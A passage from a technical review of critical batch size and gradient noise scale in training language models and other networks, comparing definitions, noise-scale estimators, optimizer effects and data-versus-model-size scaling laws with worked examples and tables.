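The answer lies somewhere between the largest batch that passes and the next one tried, so they plotted the geometric mean of the two.

The branches need time because a sudden change in batch size makes the loss jump while the optimizer's running averages adjust. Merrill and colleagues considered a wait of 2 billion tokens conservative, since their full training budget was 600 billion. They acknowledged that a longer wait could produce larger estimates, because more branches would have time to recover.

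The method depends on an assumption called local recovery, which is that a large-batch branch that has caught up with the smaller-batch ones after 2 billion tokens will keep up from then on. This is a much weaker assumption than that curvature is even or that the optimizer is plain SGD. It could still fail if a large-batch branch matched the others for a short stretch but then fell behind over the next 500 billion tokens, too slowly for the test to detect in any one window.

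They set the tolerance of 0.01 "arbitrarily" and suggested that a statistical test could replace it. The choice matters because the same difference in loss can correspond to different numbers of extra tokens. The one-step theory roughly predicts that if a branch with a very small batch lowers the loss by F during the window, at a steady rate per token, a branch with batch B lowers it by F/(1 + B/B_noise). If F is 0.06, the largest batch that stays within 0.01 is one fifth of B_noise, about what the 20% rule would give. If F is 0.02, the largest batch is B_noise itself. If F is 0.01 or less, a batch of any size passes, because even a branch that made no progress would be within the tolerance.

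Progress per token slows during training, so the same tolerance becomes more permissive. This would make the measured critical batch size rise during a run even if the noise scale stayed constant. A tolerance set as a fraction of F would avoid the problem, but it would be harder to apply when F is smaller than the fluctuations in the loss.

The branching test's result also depends on the learning-rate rule, as in Li and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments. Tao and colleagues point out that the test assumes square-root scaling, so a branch may fail only because multiplying its learning rate by √k was a poor choice.

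Other researchers define critical batch size by comparing whole training runs that use the same number of tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) defines it as the batch size above which larger batches significantly worsen the achievable loss. In its experiments, each model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. The best losses differed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 when the batch was 2 million tokens. The paper concludes that all of these sizes are below the critical batch size.

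Whether 0.004 is small depends on how many more tokens would offset it. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a fitted law for language models in which the data-dependent part of the loss is 2,085/D^0.366, where D is the number of tokens. Under that law, at 10.4 billion tokens, offsetting 0.004 would take about 2.4% more data. This is only a rough conversion because the law comes from different models and data, but it puts the 2-million-token batch well within the 20% rule.

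### Optimal and maximum stable batch size

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, regardless of training time. Critical batch size instead concerns how much extra data someone is willing to use to finish training sooner.

On the 2018 curve, the most data-efficient batch is a single example, because E = E_min + B S_min increases with B. Schaipp calls this a central problem with the formula, because in experiments with AdamW the best batch size is much larger than one and grows with the token budget.

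To allow for such an optimum, Schaipp gives batch size and steps separate terms in the loss:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ,

where N is the number of parameters and the other letters are constants to fit. With D = B × S held fixed, a larger batch reduces the b term but leaves fewer steps and so increases the c term. The two effects balance at

B_opt = (βb/γc)^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ)).

Schaipp fitted the law to a large published set of AdamW runs, using the best learning rate for each combination of model, batch size and number of steps. The fit gave B_opt ≈ 0.667 × D^0.566, or about 305,000 tokens for a budget of 10 billion tokens. This nearly matches the rule that the dataset's creators had fitted directly to the best batch sizes. The law is less convincing as a complete account of the loss, because the fitted L₀ is close to zero even though text is never perfectly predictable. Schaipp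 takes this as a sign that the formula doesn't fully capture the effect of model size.

Small batches may do worse partly because of poor optimizer settings. Zhang and colleagues found that Adam's average of squared gradients should cover more steps when the batch is small, and that lengthening it substantially improved small-batch training. A researcher who keeps the usual setting will overestimate the optimal batch size.

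The learning rate can have a similar effect. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate and compared how much data each batch size needed. Small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, as the 2018 curve predicts, but larger batches needed less to reach lower losses. The researchers concluded that the 2018 theory fails in this kind of training and replaced B_crit with two quantities: the smallest batch that can reach the target loss, and the batch that reaches it with the least data.

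However, they used the same learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁴, for batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, whereas the 2018 theory assumes a rate tuned for each batch size. At a fixed rate, a small-batch run ends up fluctuating around a higher loss than a larger-batch run can reach, so the curves could cross even if the theory were right.

Aach and colleagues define the maximum stable batch size as the largest batch that can still reach a given loss, however much extra data it needs. They expect the optimal batch size to be the smallest of the three, followed by the critical and then the maximum stable size. In their view, the criterion of Merrill and colleagues is closer to maximum stable than to critical, since it is based on whether the loss recovers and doesn't count the overhead. The arithmetic above supports this view for late checkpoints, where the loss falls by little more than the tolerance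 during the window. When the loss is falling quickly, the criterion can be stricter than the 2018 definition.

### When the target is a ranking

All of these definitions assume that the loss is what matters. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) measured critical batch size for several ranking metrics as well as for the loss, because the model's users care about the quality of its ranked list of suggestions. The model predicts a shopper's next action, such as a search, view or purchase, from a sequence of up to 256 earlier ones.

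Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the true next item is among the top ten suggestions. MRR@10 and NDCG@10 are also higher when that item is nearer the top. In MRR@10, for example, first place earns 1 point, second ½ and tenth 1/10. Brüel Gabrielsson set a target for each metric, counted the updates needed to reach it with batches of 64 to 2,048 sequences, and fitted the 2018 curve. The same training runs gave a critical batch size of 574 sequences for the loss, 544 for recall@10, 274 for NDCG@10 and 201 for MRR@10.

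| Batch size (sequences) | Updates to loss target | Sequences processed | Updates to MRR@10 target | Sequences processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7,700 | 493,000 | 5,950 | 381,000 |
| 128 | 3,250 | 416,000 | 3,650 | 467,000 |
| 256 | 1,950 | 499,000 | 2,500 | 640,000 |
| 512 | 1,450 | 742,000 | 1,850 | 947,000 |
| 1,024 | 1,300 | 1,331,000 | 1,600 | 1,638,000 |
| 2,048 | 1,550 | 3,174,000 | 1,850 | 3,789,000 |

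The loss figures don't follow the curve closely. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 128 sequences more than halves the number of updates, which can't happen on the curve, and increasing it from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of updates. The value of 574 is therefore less certain than it looks. But the gap between the metrics doesn't depend on the fit. For the loss, a batch of 128 uses the least data and a batch of 256 uses 20% more, so the 20% rule gives a critical batch size of 256. For MRR@10, the smallest batch uses the least data, and the same rule gives a critical batch size just below 128.

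Brüel Gabrielsson suggests that some metrics gain less from cleaner gradients because they respond only weakly to improvements in the loss, but this can't be the whole explanation. The model reaches the MRR@10 target before the loss target with a batch of 64, but reaches the loss target first with every larger batch. If MRR@10 depended only on the loss, the order would be the same at every batch size. Small-batch training therefore seems to produce better rankings at the top of the list at the same loss.

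The training method may be the reason. The model learns to pick the true next item out of the items in the same batch, so a larger batch gives it more wrong answers to choose from. Changing the batch size therefore changes the task as well as the noise, whereas the trade-off curve assumes that the model minimizes the same loss at every batch size.

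## Does gradient noise predict the critical batch size?

The 2018 theory predicts that the critical batch size equals the noise scale averaged over training. If so, one run with a small batch could replace the many runs needed to measure the critical batch size directly. In the original experiments, the prediction was right to within a factor of about 20, across tasks whose critical batch sizes differed by a factor of tens of thousands. In later tests on large language models, the noise scale was much lower than the measured critical batch size.

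### A nearly free measurement

Nobody can observe the true gradient G during training, but the length of a batch gradient contains information about both G and the noise. On average,

E|G_est|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B.

The noise makes batch gradients longer, and its contribution shrinks as the batch grows. Squared lengths at two batch sizes therefore give two equations with two unknowns. McCandlish and colleagues solved them to get

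|G|² ≈ (B_big |G_big|² − B_small |G_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

tr(Σ) ≈ (|G_small|² − |G_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big).

Data-parallel training provides both gradient lengths, because each device's gradient covers B_small examples and the average over all devices covers B_big. The software only has to compute the gradient's length before and after averaging.

Suppose eight devices process 32 examples each, for a total batch of 256. The squared length of the gradient is typically 33 on each device and 5 after averaging across devices. Then |G|² is (256 × 5 − 32 × 33)/224 = 1, and tr(Σ) is 28/(1/32 − 1/256) = 1,024. The simple noise scale, B_simple, is tr(Σ)/|G|², or 1,024 examples.

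The estimate of |G|² is fragile because it comes from a small difference between two large numbers, here 1,280 and 1,056. If the squared length after averaging is 4.1 on one step instead of 5, the estimate of tr(Σ) rises by only 3%, but the estimate of |G|² falls to −0.03 and the ratio becomes meaningless. Averaging the ratios over many steps doesn't solve this. If |G|² comes out as 0.5 on one step and 1.5 on the next, with tr(Σ) steady at 1,024, the two ratios are 2,048 and 683, and their average is 1,365. Averaging |G|² before dividing gives the correct 1,024. McCandlish and colleagues therefore kept separate moving averages of tr(Σ) and |G|² and divided the first by the second.

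The length of the moving averages needs some tuning. Aach and colleagues found that short averages left the noise scale of a language model erratic, while very long ones smoothed away real changes. The ratio of B_big to B_small made little difference.

### Measuring single examples

The device method's precision depends on how the work is divided, and the method can't be used on a single device. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) showed by simulation that, for a given number of examples processed, a smaller B_small always gives a more precise estimate, while the choice of B_big doesn't matter. The best B_small is therefore one, which requires computing the length of every example's gradient.

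Training software doesn't normally compute the length of each example's gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of contributions from every token in every example, and the software adds them all at once. Gray and colleagues' method first adds up the contributions from the tokens within each example, records the squared length of the result, and then adds the examples together. This takes little extra arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, because the chip has to hold a separate gradient for each example.

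The researchers found that they could estimate the noise scale from the LayerNorm layers alone, which rescale the signals inside a transformer. These layers have far fewer parameters than the weight matrices, so their per-example gradients contain far fewer values. In a language model with 111 million parameters, the noise scale of the whole model closely followed that of the LayerNorm layers and was about 1.4 times as large. Custom code measured the LayerNorm gradients with almost no slowdown. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the GPUs reached 57% of their peak arithmetic speed when measuring only these layers, compared with 40% when measuring every layer. The evidence from the larger model is weaker because a bug scaled down the measured gradients by a constant factor. The researchers corrected the figures using the device method but did not repeat the run.

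They also used the noise scale to guide a gradual increase in batch size for the smaller model, which cut training time by 18% compared with a fixed batch. Starting with a small batch therefore helped, but the comparison included no other schedule, so we can't tell whether the noise scale identified the best sizes.

### Training temperature

The measured noise scale depends on the learning rate as well as the task. McCandlish and colleagues defined the temperature of training as the learning rate η divided by the best learning rate for the batch size B. For plain SGD with small batches, the best rate is proportional to B, so the temperature is roughly proportional to η/B. They predicted that the noise scale would be inversely proportional to temperature.

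A one-parameter bowl with curvature h illustrates why. At a constant learning rate, SGD never settles at the minimum, because noise keeps pushing the parameter away while the slope pulls it back. If ηh is small, the average squared distance from the minimum settles at ησ²/(2hB), where σ² is the variance of single-example gradients. The slope is h times the distance, so the average squared slope is hησ²/(2B). Dividing σ² by this gives

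B_simple = 2B/(hη).

With a curvature of 4, a batch of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, B_simple is 5,000. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0025 raises B_simple to 20,000, even though the data and the loss function are the same. The parameter stays closer to the minimum, where the slope is gentler but the noise is just as large.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction on a small image classifier, trained with SGD on photographed house numbers (SVHN), and on an LSTM, an older type of language model, trained with Adam on the Billion Word corpus. Early in training, they briefly cut η/B by a factor of 16 by reducing the learning rate, enlarging the batch, or both. In every case the simple noise scale rose 16-fold, then returned to roughly its earlier value when they restored the settings.

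A learning rate that is too low inflates the noise scale, so a batch size chosen directly from that measurement will be too large. A rate that is too high has the opposite effect. The noise scale is only meaningful in a run whose learning rate is already close to its best value, which limits how much searching it can replace.

The batch size of that run matters much less. McCandlish and colleagues found that well-tuned runs with different batch sizes had the same noise scale at the same loss, so a small-batch run is enough to measure it. In newer GPT-style models, Aach and colleagues found that well-tuned runs with batches from about 131,000 to 2.1 million tokens had similar noise scales throughout training, while runs that ended with a worse loss often had very different ones.

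Gray and colleagues repeated the temperature test on their 111-million-parameter model. The noise scale responded to the learning rate as predicted, but not to the batch size, possibly because of Adam. Adam's best learning rate grows more slowly than the batch size, often roughly as its square root, so a 16-fold larger batch should lower the temperature only about fourfold once the optimizer has adjusted. In the 2018 test with Adam, the altered settings lasted between 100 and 1,500 steps, and Adam's average of squared gradients needed about 1,000 steps to respond fully. The run with the largest batch took the fewest steps, so it probably returned to the normal settings before Adam had adjusted.

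### The 2018 comparison

McCandlish and colleagues compared the B_crit from their fitted trade-off curves with the B_simple they measured during a single well-tuned run of each task. The table gives averages over training, in images, tokens or game frames.

| Task | B_crit | B_simple | B_simple / B_crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier (handwritten digits) | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN classifier | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
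| CIFAR-10 classifier (small photographs) | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet classifier | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| SVHN autoencoder | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| SVHN variational autoencoder | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word language model | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Dota 1v1 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |

For seven Atari games, the critical batch sizes ranged from 400 to 8,000 frames and the noise scales from 1,000 to 20,000. A search over batch sizes would have taken too much compute for the full five-a-side version of Dota, so its noise scale of 24 million could be compared only with the batch size already in use, about 8 million.

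These results explain much of the variation in useful batch sizes. The largest critical batch size in the table is 75,000 times the smallest, and a gradient noise measurement from one run placed each task in roughly the right part of that range. Gradient noise and critical batch size also rose during training, usually together.

The noise scale is much less reliable for choosing a specific batch size. According to the fitted curve, training the SVHN classifier with a batch of 4,000 instead of 500 would take 44% fewer steps but 4.5 times as many images. For Dota 1v1, using a batch of 300,000 instead of 3 million would take 45% fewer frames but 5.5 times as many steps.

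McCandlish and colleagues reported that the ratio of B_simple to B_crit varied by about an order of magnitude between tasks, and they had no explanation for this. Their averages show a wider spread, from 0.05 for the autoencoders to 8 for the SVHN classifier. Because B_simple underestimates B_crit on some tasks and overestimates it on others, no single correction factor could fix the errors.

### Larger language models

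The 2018 language model was a single-layer LSTM that read 20 tokens at a time. Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo 1B and 7B, two transformers from the Allen Institute for AI with about 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured critical batch size by branching short runs from saved checkpoints, and found that it levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens.

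Merrill and colleagues also estimated the noise scale at checkpoints from the start of training to step 400,000, using batches of 1 and 64 documents and averaging each part of the estimate over 4,096 batches. For both models, the noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size. It followed a similar pattern during training in the 1B model, but did not clearly do so in the 7B model. The mismatch in the 7B model is the more serious problem, because multiplying by a constant could correct a constant error but not a different trend. They concluded that the noise scale is not a reliable proxy. Tao and colleagues take a milder view, calling B_simple a useful intuition for where returns diminish but not an exact estimator.

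Temperature is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the noise scale is inversely proportional to temperature, underestimating it by a factor of 100 would require a learning rate about 100 times the best value, and training would normally fail at that rate.

OpenGNS, the dataset that Aach and colleagues released in November 2026, covers more kinds of model. It contains 433 training runs:

- 180 runs of image classifiers with 11 to 179 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10
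- 178 runs of GPT-style language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of web text
- 75 runs of diffusion transformers, which generate images, with 11 to 169 million parameters, trained on ImageNet

All runs used AdamW, and the measurements came from the raw gradients, before the optimizer processed them. For each batch size, the researchers chose the learning rate that reached a given loss with the fewest examples. They then applied the 20% rule, with the smallest batch as the reference.

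The noise scale was higher than the critical batch size for the classifiers and lower for the language and diffusion models, though not by orders of magnitude as in OLMo. The researchers ran most settings only once. When they repeated the classifier runs with a second random seed, the noise scale hardly changed, but the critical batch size varied by a small factor. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from error in the measured critical batch size rather than in the noise scale.

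### Different definitions

A looser definition of critical batch size gives a larger value, so the same noise scale looks lower by comparison. Part of the gap that Merrill and colleagues found between the two could come from their fixed loss tolerance, which becomes looser late in training.

Aach and colleagues tested how the definition of critical batch size affects the comparison by allowing overheads of 10%, 30% and 50%. For the language and diffusion models, the noise scale was below the critical batch size at every threshold, although the gap was smaller at the stricter thresholds. For the classifiers, it was above the critical batch size at 10% and 30%, but close to it at 50%.

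When converted to the 2018 definition, the classifiers' overestimate becomes an underestimate, because a 50% overhead corresponds to only half of B_crit. For the language models, the noise scale was too low even at a 10% overhead, which corresponds to about a tenth of B_crit, so it would be more than ten times too low after conversion. This brings it closer to the OLMo result. The conversion is rough because it assumes that the runs follow the curve and that the reference batch is negligible, and the largest language models had no runs at the smallest batch sizes.

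Definitions can't be the whole explanation, though, because McCandlish and colleagues used the same definition for every task and their ratios still differed by a factor of 160.

### Adam instead of SGD

B_simple depends only on the gradients at the current point in training, so it has the same value whichever optimizer takes the next step, but the critical batch size depends on the optimizer. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) found that adding momentum to SGD extended the range in which doubling the batch halved the number of steps. It also found that K-FAC, an optimizer that rescales the gradient using an estimate of curvature, had the largest critical batch size on every task tested. B_simple could still change indirectly, because optimizers lead the parameters to different places, but its formula doesn't ensure that this change matches the change in critical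 batch size.

Adam also reduces the influence of the noisiest parameters. It divides each gradient component by about |G_i|√(1 + B_i/B), where G_i is the component's true value, B is the batch size, and B_i is the component's per-example variance divided by G_i². Components with a larger B_i therefore have a larger divisor relative to |G_i|. This per-parameter noise scale appears in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021).

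An obvious remedy is to measure the noise scale after this rescaling. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did so for a language model with 164 million parameters in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, and used the result as their estimate of critical batch size. The rescaled noise scale stayed above the batch size throughout training with batches of 512 sequences and below it with batches of 8,192, which puts their estimate between about 0.5 million and 8 million tokens. The noise scale rose when they switched from the small batch to the large one partway through training.

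Some of this dependence on batch size is built into the formula, because Adam's divisors include the noise of the current batch. In the earlier example, with slopes of 0.2 and 1 and noise variances of 100 and 4, divisors from batches of 10 give a rescaled noise scale of about 18, divisors from batches of 100 give 100, and divisors from nearly exact gradients give 1,252. A measurement from a small-batch run could therefore be far too low for someone deciding whether to use a large batch.

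The 2018 results don't suggest that Adam is the main problem. McCandlish and colleagues had mixed results with gradients rescaled this way. On the SVHN classifier, the ordinary B_simple predicted the critical batch size very accurately with Adam but was much too high with SGD. Every run in OpenGNS used AdamW, yet under the 20% rule the predictions were too high on some tasks and too low on others.

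### Uneven curvature

B_simple ignores curvature, so it can be too low when the noise lies in the sharper directions and too high when the gradient does.

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on the SVHN classifier trained with SGD. They took gradients from batches of various sizes and searched along each gradient for the step that lowered the loss most. They then estimated B_noise without computing the Hessian by fitting the progress formula to the results. B_noise was somewhat closer to B_crit than B_simple was, so curvature explained part of B_simple's error.

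*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) provides indirect evidence from language models. In its experiments, increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training led to a higher loss than continuing with the small batch. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this difference over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in the same number of random directions hardly helped. The extra loss from a large batch can thus depend heavily on a tiny set of sharp directions, to which B_simple gives no extra weight.

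Aach and colleagues suggest that language data makes curvature especially uneven because a few tokens are very common and most are rare. This would fit the low noise scales of language models if the noise lies mostly in the sharp directions. But neither they nor Merrill and colleagues measured B_noise, so it is still unclear how much of the gap in large language models comes from curvature.

### Noise scales for sign-based and spectral optimizers

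Naganuma and colleagues instead derived a new noise scale for each type of optimizer. For spectral descent, the simplified relative of Muon, they replaced the sums of standard deviations and slopes in the sign-descent formula with nuclear norms. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. The noise scale is

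(nuclear norm of C^½)² / (nuclear norm of G)²,

where G is the gradient of one weight matrix and C is the covariance of its noise, added up over the columns.

With SGD, a batch equal to B_noise achieves half the maximum progress per step. For sign and spectral descent, the guaranteed share of the maximum at batch size B is (1 − √(noise scale/B))², which reaches one half only when B is about 11.7 times the noise scale. If something similar holds for AdamW and Muon, a batch equal to the noise scale would be too small, which is the direction of the error in language models. However, the formula is a lower bound on progress. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the multiplier loose, and they choose its value by experiment.

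Their estimator is also biased. It measures how much the gradients vary across devices, treating each as a separate sample, but it uses the averaged gradient as the signal without subtracting the remaining noise. In the example with eight devices, the equivalent shortcut for SGD would use 5 instead of 1 for |G|² and give a noise scale of 205 instead of 1,024. The estimate therefore depends partly on the current batch size and is too low when noise dominates.

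Even so, adjusting the batch size with the new noise scales worked better than using the ordinary one. Naganuma and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 3.2 billion tokens with each of five optimizers, increasing the batch size as the noise scale rose. For every optimizer, the final loss averaged over ten random seeds was lower with the new noise scale than with the ordinary one.

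| Optimizer | Best constant batch | Ordinary noise scale | New noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | 3.936 | 3.891 | 3.840 |
| Sign descent with momentum | 3.374 | 3.384 | 3.371 |
| AdamW | 3.299 | 3.313 | 3.303 |
| Spectral descent | 3.749 | 3.744 | 3.729 |
| Muon | 3.304 | 3.318 | 3.306 |

With AdamW, Muon and sign descent with momentum, the new method reached the constant-batch loss in about two thirds fewer steps. The advantage was less consistent in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens. There, the method lowered sign descent's loss from 3.142 with a constant batch of 256 sequences to 2.995, but with AdamW it never matched the constant batch, finishing at 2.802 against 2.770. These runs tested schedules with a tuned multiplier, so they show that the new noise scales can help decide when to enlarge a batch, but not that the scales predict a separately measured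 critical batch size.

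## What the critical batch size depends on in language models

Measuring a critical batch size takes many training runs, so researchers have looked for a rule that predicts it from quantities they know in advance. The first rule for transformers used only the loss the model reaches. Later experiments suggest that the critical batch size depends instead on the number of training tokens, and hardly at all on model size. It also depends on the choice of optimizer.

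### A law based on the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the 2018 trade-off curve to transformers at a range of losses. The resulting critical batch sizes followed a power law:

B_crit = B* / L^(1/α_B), with B* ≈ 2 × 10⁸ tokens and α_B ≈ 0.21.

The exponent 1/α_B is about 4.8, so the critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. The law gives 2 × 10⁸/187, or about 1.1 million tokens, at a loss of 3, and 2 × 10⁸/27, or about 7.4 million tokens, at a loss of 2.

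Two models of different sizes had the same critical batch size at the same loss. This suggests that a larger model can use larger batches only because it reaches a lower loss.

The form of the formula is partly provisional. Kaplan and colleagues expected the critical batch size to become infinite as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, but they didn't know that value, so they chose a formula that becomes infinite at zero loss. Real losses stop falling well above zero. The fitted loss law that Schaipp quotes puts the lowest possible loss at about 1.82, where the 2020 formula gives a critical batch size of only 11.6 million tokens.

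The constants also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues expected that changing the tokenizer would multiply every loss by some factor. If that factor is 1.1, their formula with unchanged constants gives a critical batch size 36% lower for an equally good model. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) therefore keeps the formula but calls for re-estimating both constants, which it describes as a simple step.

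### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI measured the gradient noise scale while training GPT-3, a family of eight language models, and used it to guide the choice of batch size. The three smallest models, with 125 to 760 million parameters, used batches of 0.5 million tokens. The batch size was 1 million tokens for the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, 2 million for those with 6.7 and 13 billion, and 3.2 million for the largest, with 175 billion.

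All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the batch size grew with model size and not with the amount of data. This is consistent with the critical batch size depending on loss, since larger models reach lower losses on the same data. If it depends on the amount of data instead, the smallest model could have used the same 3.2-million-token batch as the largest. The chosen batch sizes don't show which explanation is right, because hardware and caution may also have influenced them.

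### Separating data from model size

Compute-optimal training makes it hard to tell whether the critical batch size depends on model size or on the amount of training data, because the two grow together. The usual recipe, Chinchilla scaling, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. With the Chinchilla ratio, the critical batch size under their 20% rule grew as N^0.47, where N is the number of parameters. They then varied model size and the amount of data separately.

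With the data fixed at about 3.1 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087, where N is the number of parameters, so a model eight times larger could use a batch just 20% larger. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters and the data varied from 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount, the critical batch size grew about as fast as it had when model and data grew together. The fitted critical batch size for this model is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens.

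The 2020 law's predictions are wrong for both comparisons, too high in one and too low in the other. The predictions in the table were calculated by estimating how much the loss would fall in each case, using the loss law that Schaipp quotes, and then applying the 2020 law. The last column shows the measured values converted to the 2018 definition of critical batch size, which Kaplan and colleagues used.

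| Change | Growth predicted from loss | Growth measured, 20% rule | Growth measured, 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the parameters, same data | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 14 times the data, same parameters | 2.4-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.6-fold |

The predictions are rough because the loss law comes from different models and text. Still, the loss-based law overestimates the effect of a larger model on the critical batch size and underestimates the effect of more data.

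Zhang and colleagues found that context length, and whether a model was enlarged by width or depth, made little difference to the critical batch size. The curves were similar for context lengths of 512 to 4,096 tokens. When they enlarged a 151-million-parameter model to 604 million parameters, doubling its width and quadrupling its depth gave overlapping results.

### Two theoretical arguments

Zhang and colleagues argue for each half of this result separately. Their argument for model size uses the fact that a network's loss curve approaches a limit as its layers widen, if initial weights and learning rates scale suitably with width. This holds for any given batch size, including a batch that contains the whole dataset. Once the curves for all batch sizes have stopped changing, the critical batch size must have stopped changing too.

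The theorem covers only widths at which the loss curves have stopped changing, where a wider model no longer reaches a lower loss. Real language models still improve with size, so the theorem doesn't explain why, in the experiments, their critical batch size levels off before their loss does as models grow.

The argument that critical batch size depends on the amount of data uses linear regression trained with SGD. The final error depends on the learning rate η and batch size B only through their ratio, η/B. A higher ratio moves the parameters away from their starting point faster but leaves more noise in the result. More data gives the parameters more time to cover the distance, so the best ratio falls. Because the learning rate can't exceed a stability limit, training finishes in the fewest steps when η stays near that limit and the ratio is lowered by raising B.

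How fast B grows depends on the problem. Suppose that the i-th largest curvature is proportional to i^(−a), and that the i-th direction's share of the initial error is proportional to i^(−b). If b is greater than a, the critical batch size grows as

D^(1 − a/min(b, 2a + 1)).

With a = 2 and b = 4, this is the square root of D. With a = 2 and b = 3, it is only the cube root, and if b is no greater than a, the critical batch size stays at one. The theory explains why more data can allow larger batches, but it doesn't require an exponent near one half.

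### Power Lines

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested the role of data on a larger scale. They used AdamW to train about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, mostly on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run, as is common in practice. This makes it hard to measure how many steps a model needs to reach a target loss, because the schedule depends on knowing the length of the run in advance.

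To solve this, they trained several runs of different lengths at each batch size and fitted a curve of final loss against tokens. They used each curve to estimate how many tokens that batch size would need to reach a given loss, then fitted the 2018 trade-off curve to those estimates.

The critical batch size followed a power law in D_min, the fewest tokens that could reach the target. The fit was 0.0471 × D_min^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 4 million tokens when D_min is 10 billion. The optimal batch size grew more slowly with the amount of data D, as D^0.383. For a given amount of data, neither depended on model size.

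The law also held at a larger scale than the runs used to fit it. A full set of runs was too expensive for the 3.3-billion-parameter model, so Bergsma and colleagues estimated its B_crit from two. One used a batch of 2,016 sequences for 23 tokens per parameter, and the other used a batch of 4,032 for 30. Their losses were almost equal, at 2.1688 and 2.1695. On the trade-off curve, the tokens needed to reach a given loss are D_min(1 + B/B_crit), so two runs with the same loss are enough to solve for both unknowns. This gave a B_crit of about 4,610 sequences and a D_min of about 16 tokens per parameter. For that amount of data, the fitted law predicts a B_crit of about 4,250.

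A comparison with older work on BERT, a language model from 2018, is looser. The law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT's training data. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the developers of LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, saw no speedup when they raised the batch size from about 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens. But with a critical batch size of 12 million, the trade-off curve predicts that this increase would reduce the number of steps by about 29%.

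### How certain is the exponent?

Bergsma and colleagues found it striking that their exponent, 0.462, was so close to the 0.47 of Zhang and colleagues, given how much the experiments differed. The agreement is partly accidental, because the 20% value includes a constant part that doesn't grow with data. Removing it raises the exponent to about 0.58 over the range of data tested. When Bergsma and colleagues included their larger runs, their exponent rose to between 0.49 and 0.53. The critical batch size thus grows roughly as the square root of the data, though the true exponent could be somewhat higher or lower.

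That uncertainty matters for extrapolation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses 22.91 × D^0.47 to set a ceiling on batch size for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, then subtracts 20% for safety and rounds down to a power of two. The data behind the formula extend only to about 25 billion tokens, so a margin is sensible for the longest runs.

Whether the critical batch size is taken to depend on loss or on data also changes forecasts of how long future training runs will take. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their law that the best number of steps grows only as the 0.03 power of computation. A run with 10,000 times the computation would need about a third more steps, and larger batches would account for nearly all the extra data. Under Chinchilla scaling, data grows as the square root of computation. If the critical batch size grows as the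 square root of data, the same run would need about ten times as many steps.

### Growth during a run

While the studies above compare whole runs, Merrill and colleagues used their branching method to track how the critical batch size changed during the training of OLMo 1B and 7B. It started near zero, grew quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar, further evidence that model size matters little.

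Because the critical batch size grows during a run, the best fixed batch size should be larger for longer runs. Merrill and colleagues tried to derive the square-root law from this, assuming that the best fixed batch size is the average of the critical batch size over the run. If the critical batch size grows as the square root of the tokens seen, its average is two thirds of its final value, so the average also grows as the square root. If the critical batch size grows logarithmically, the average does too, approximately. If it levels off, the average eventually does too, and the square-root law must fail for long enough runs.

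The OLMo curves don't clearly show which of these cases applies. From the 1B model's curve, the researchers judged that the critical batch size had reached 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens and 4,096 by 503 billion. A square-root law conflicts only with the flat part of the curve. It predicts a 1.7-fold increase between those two token counts, close to the doubling they found.

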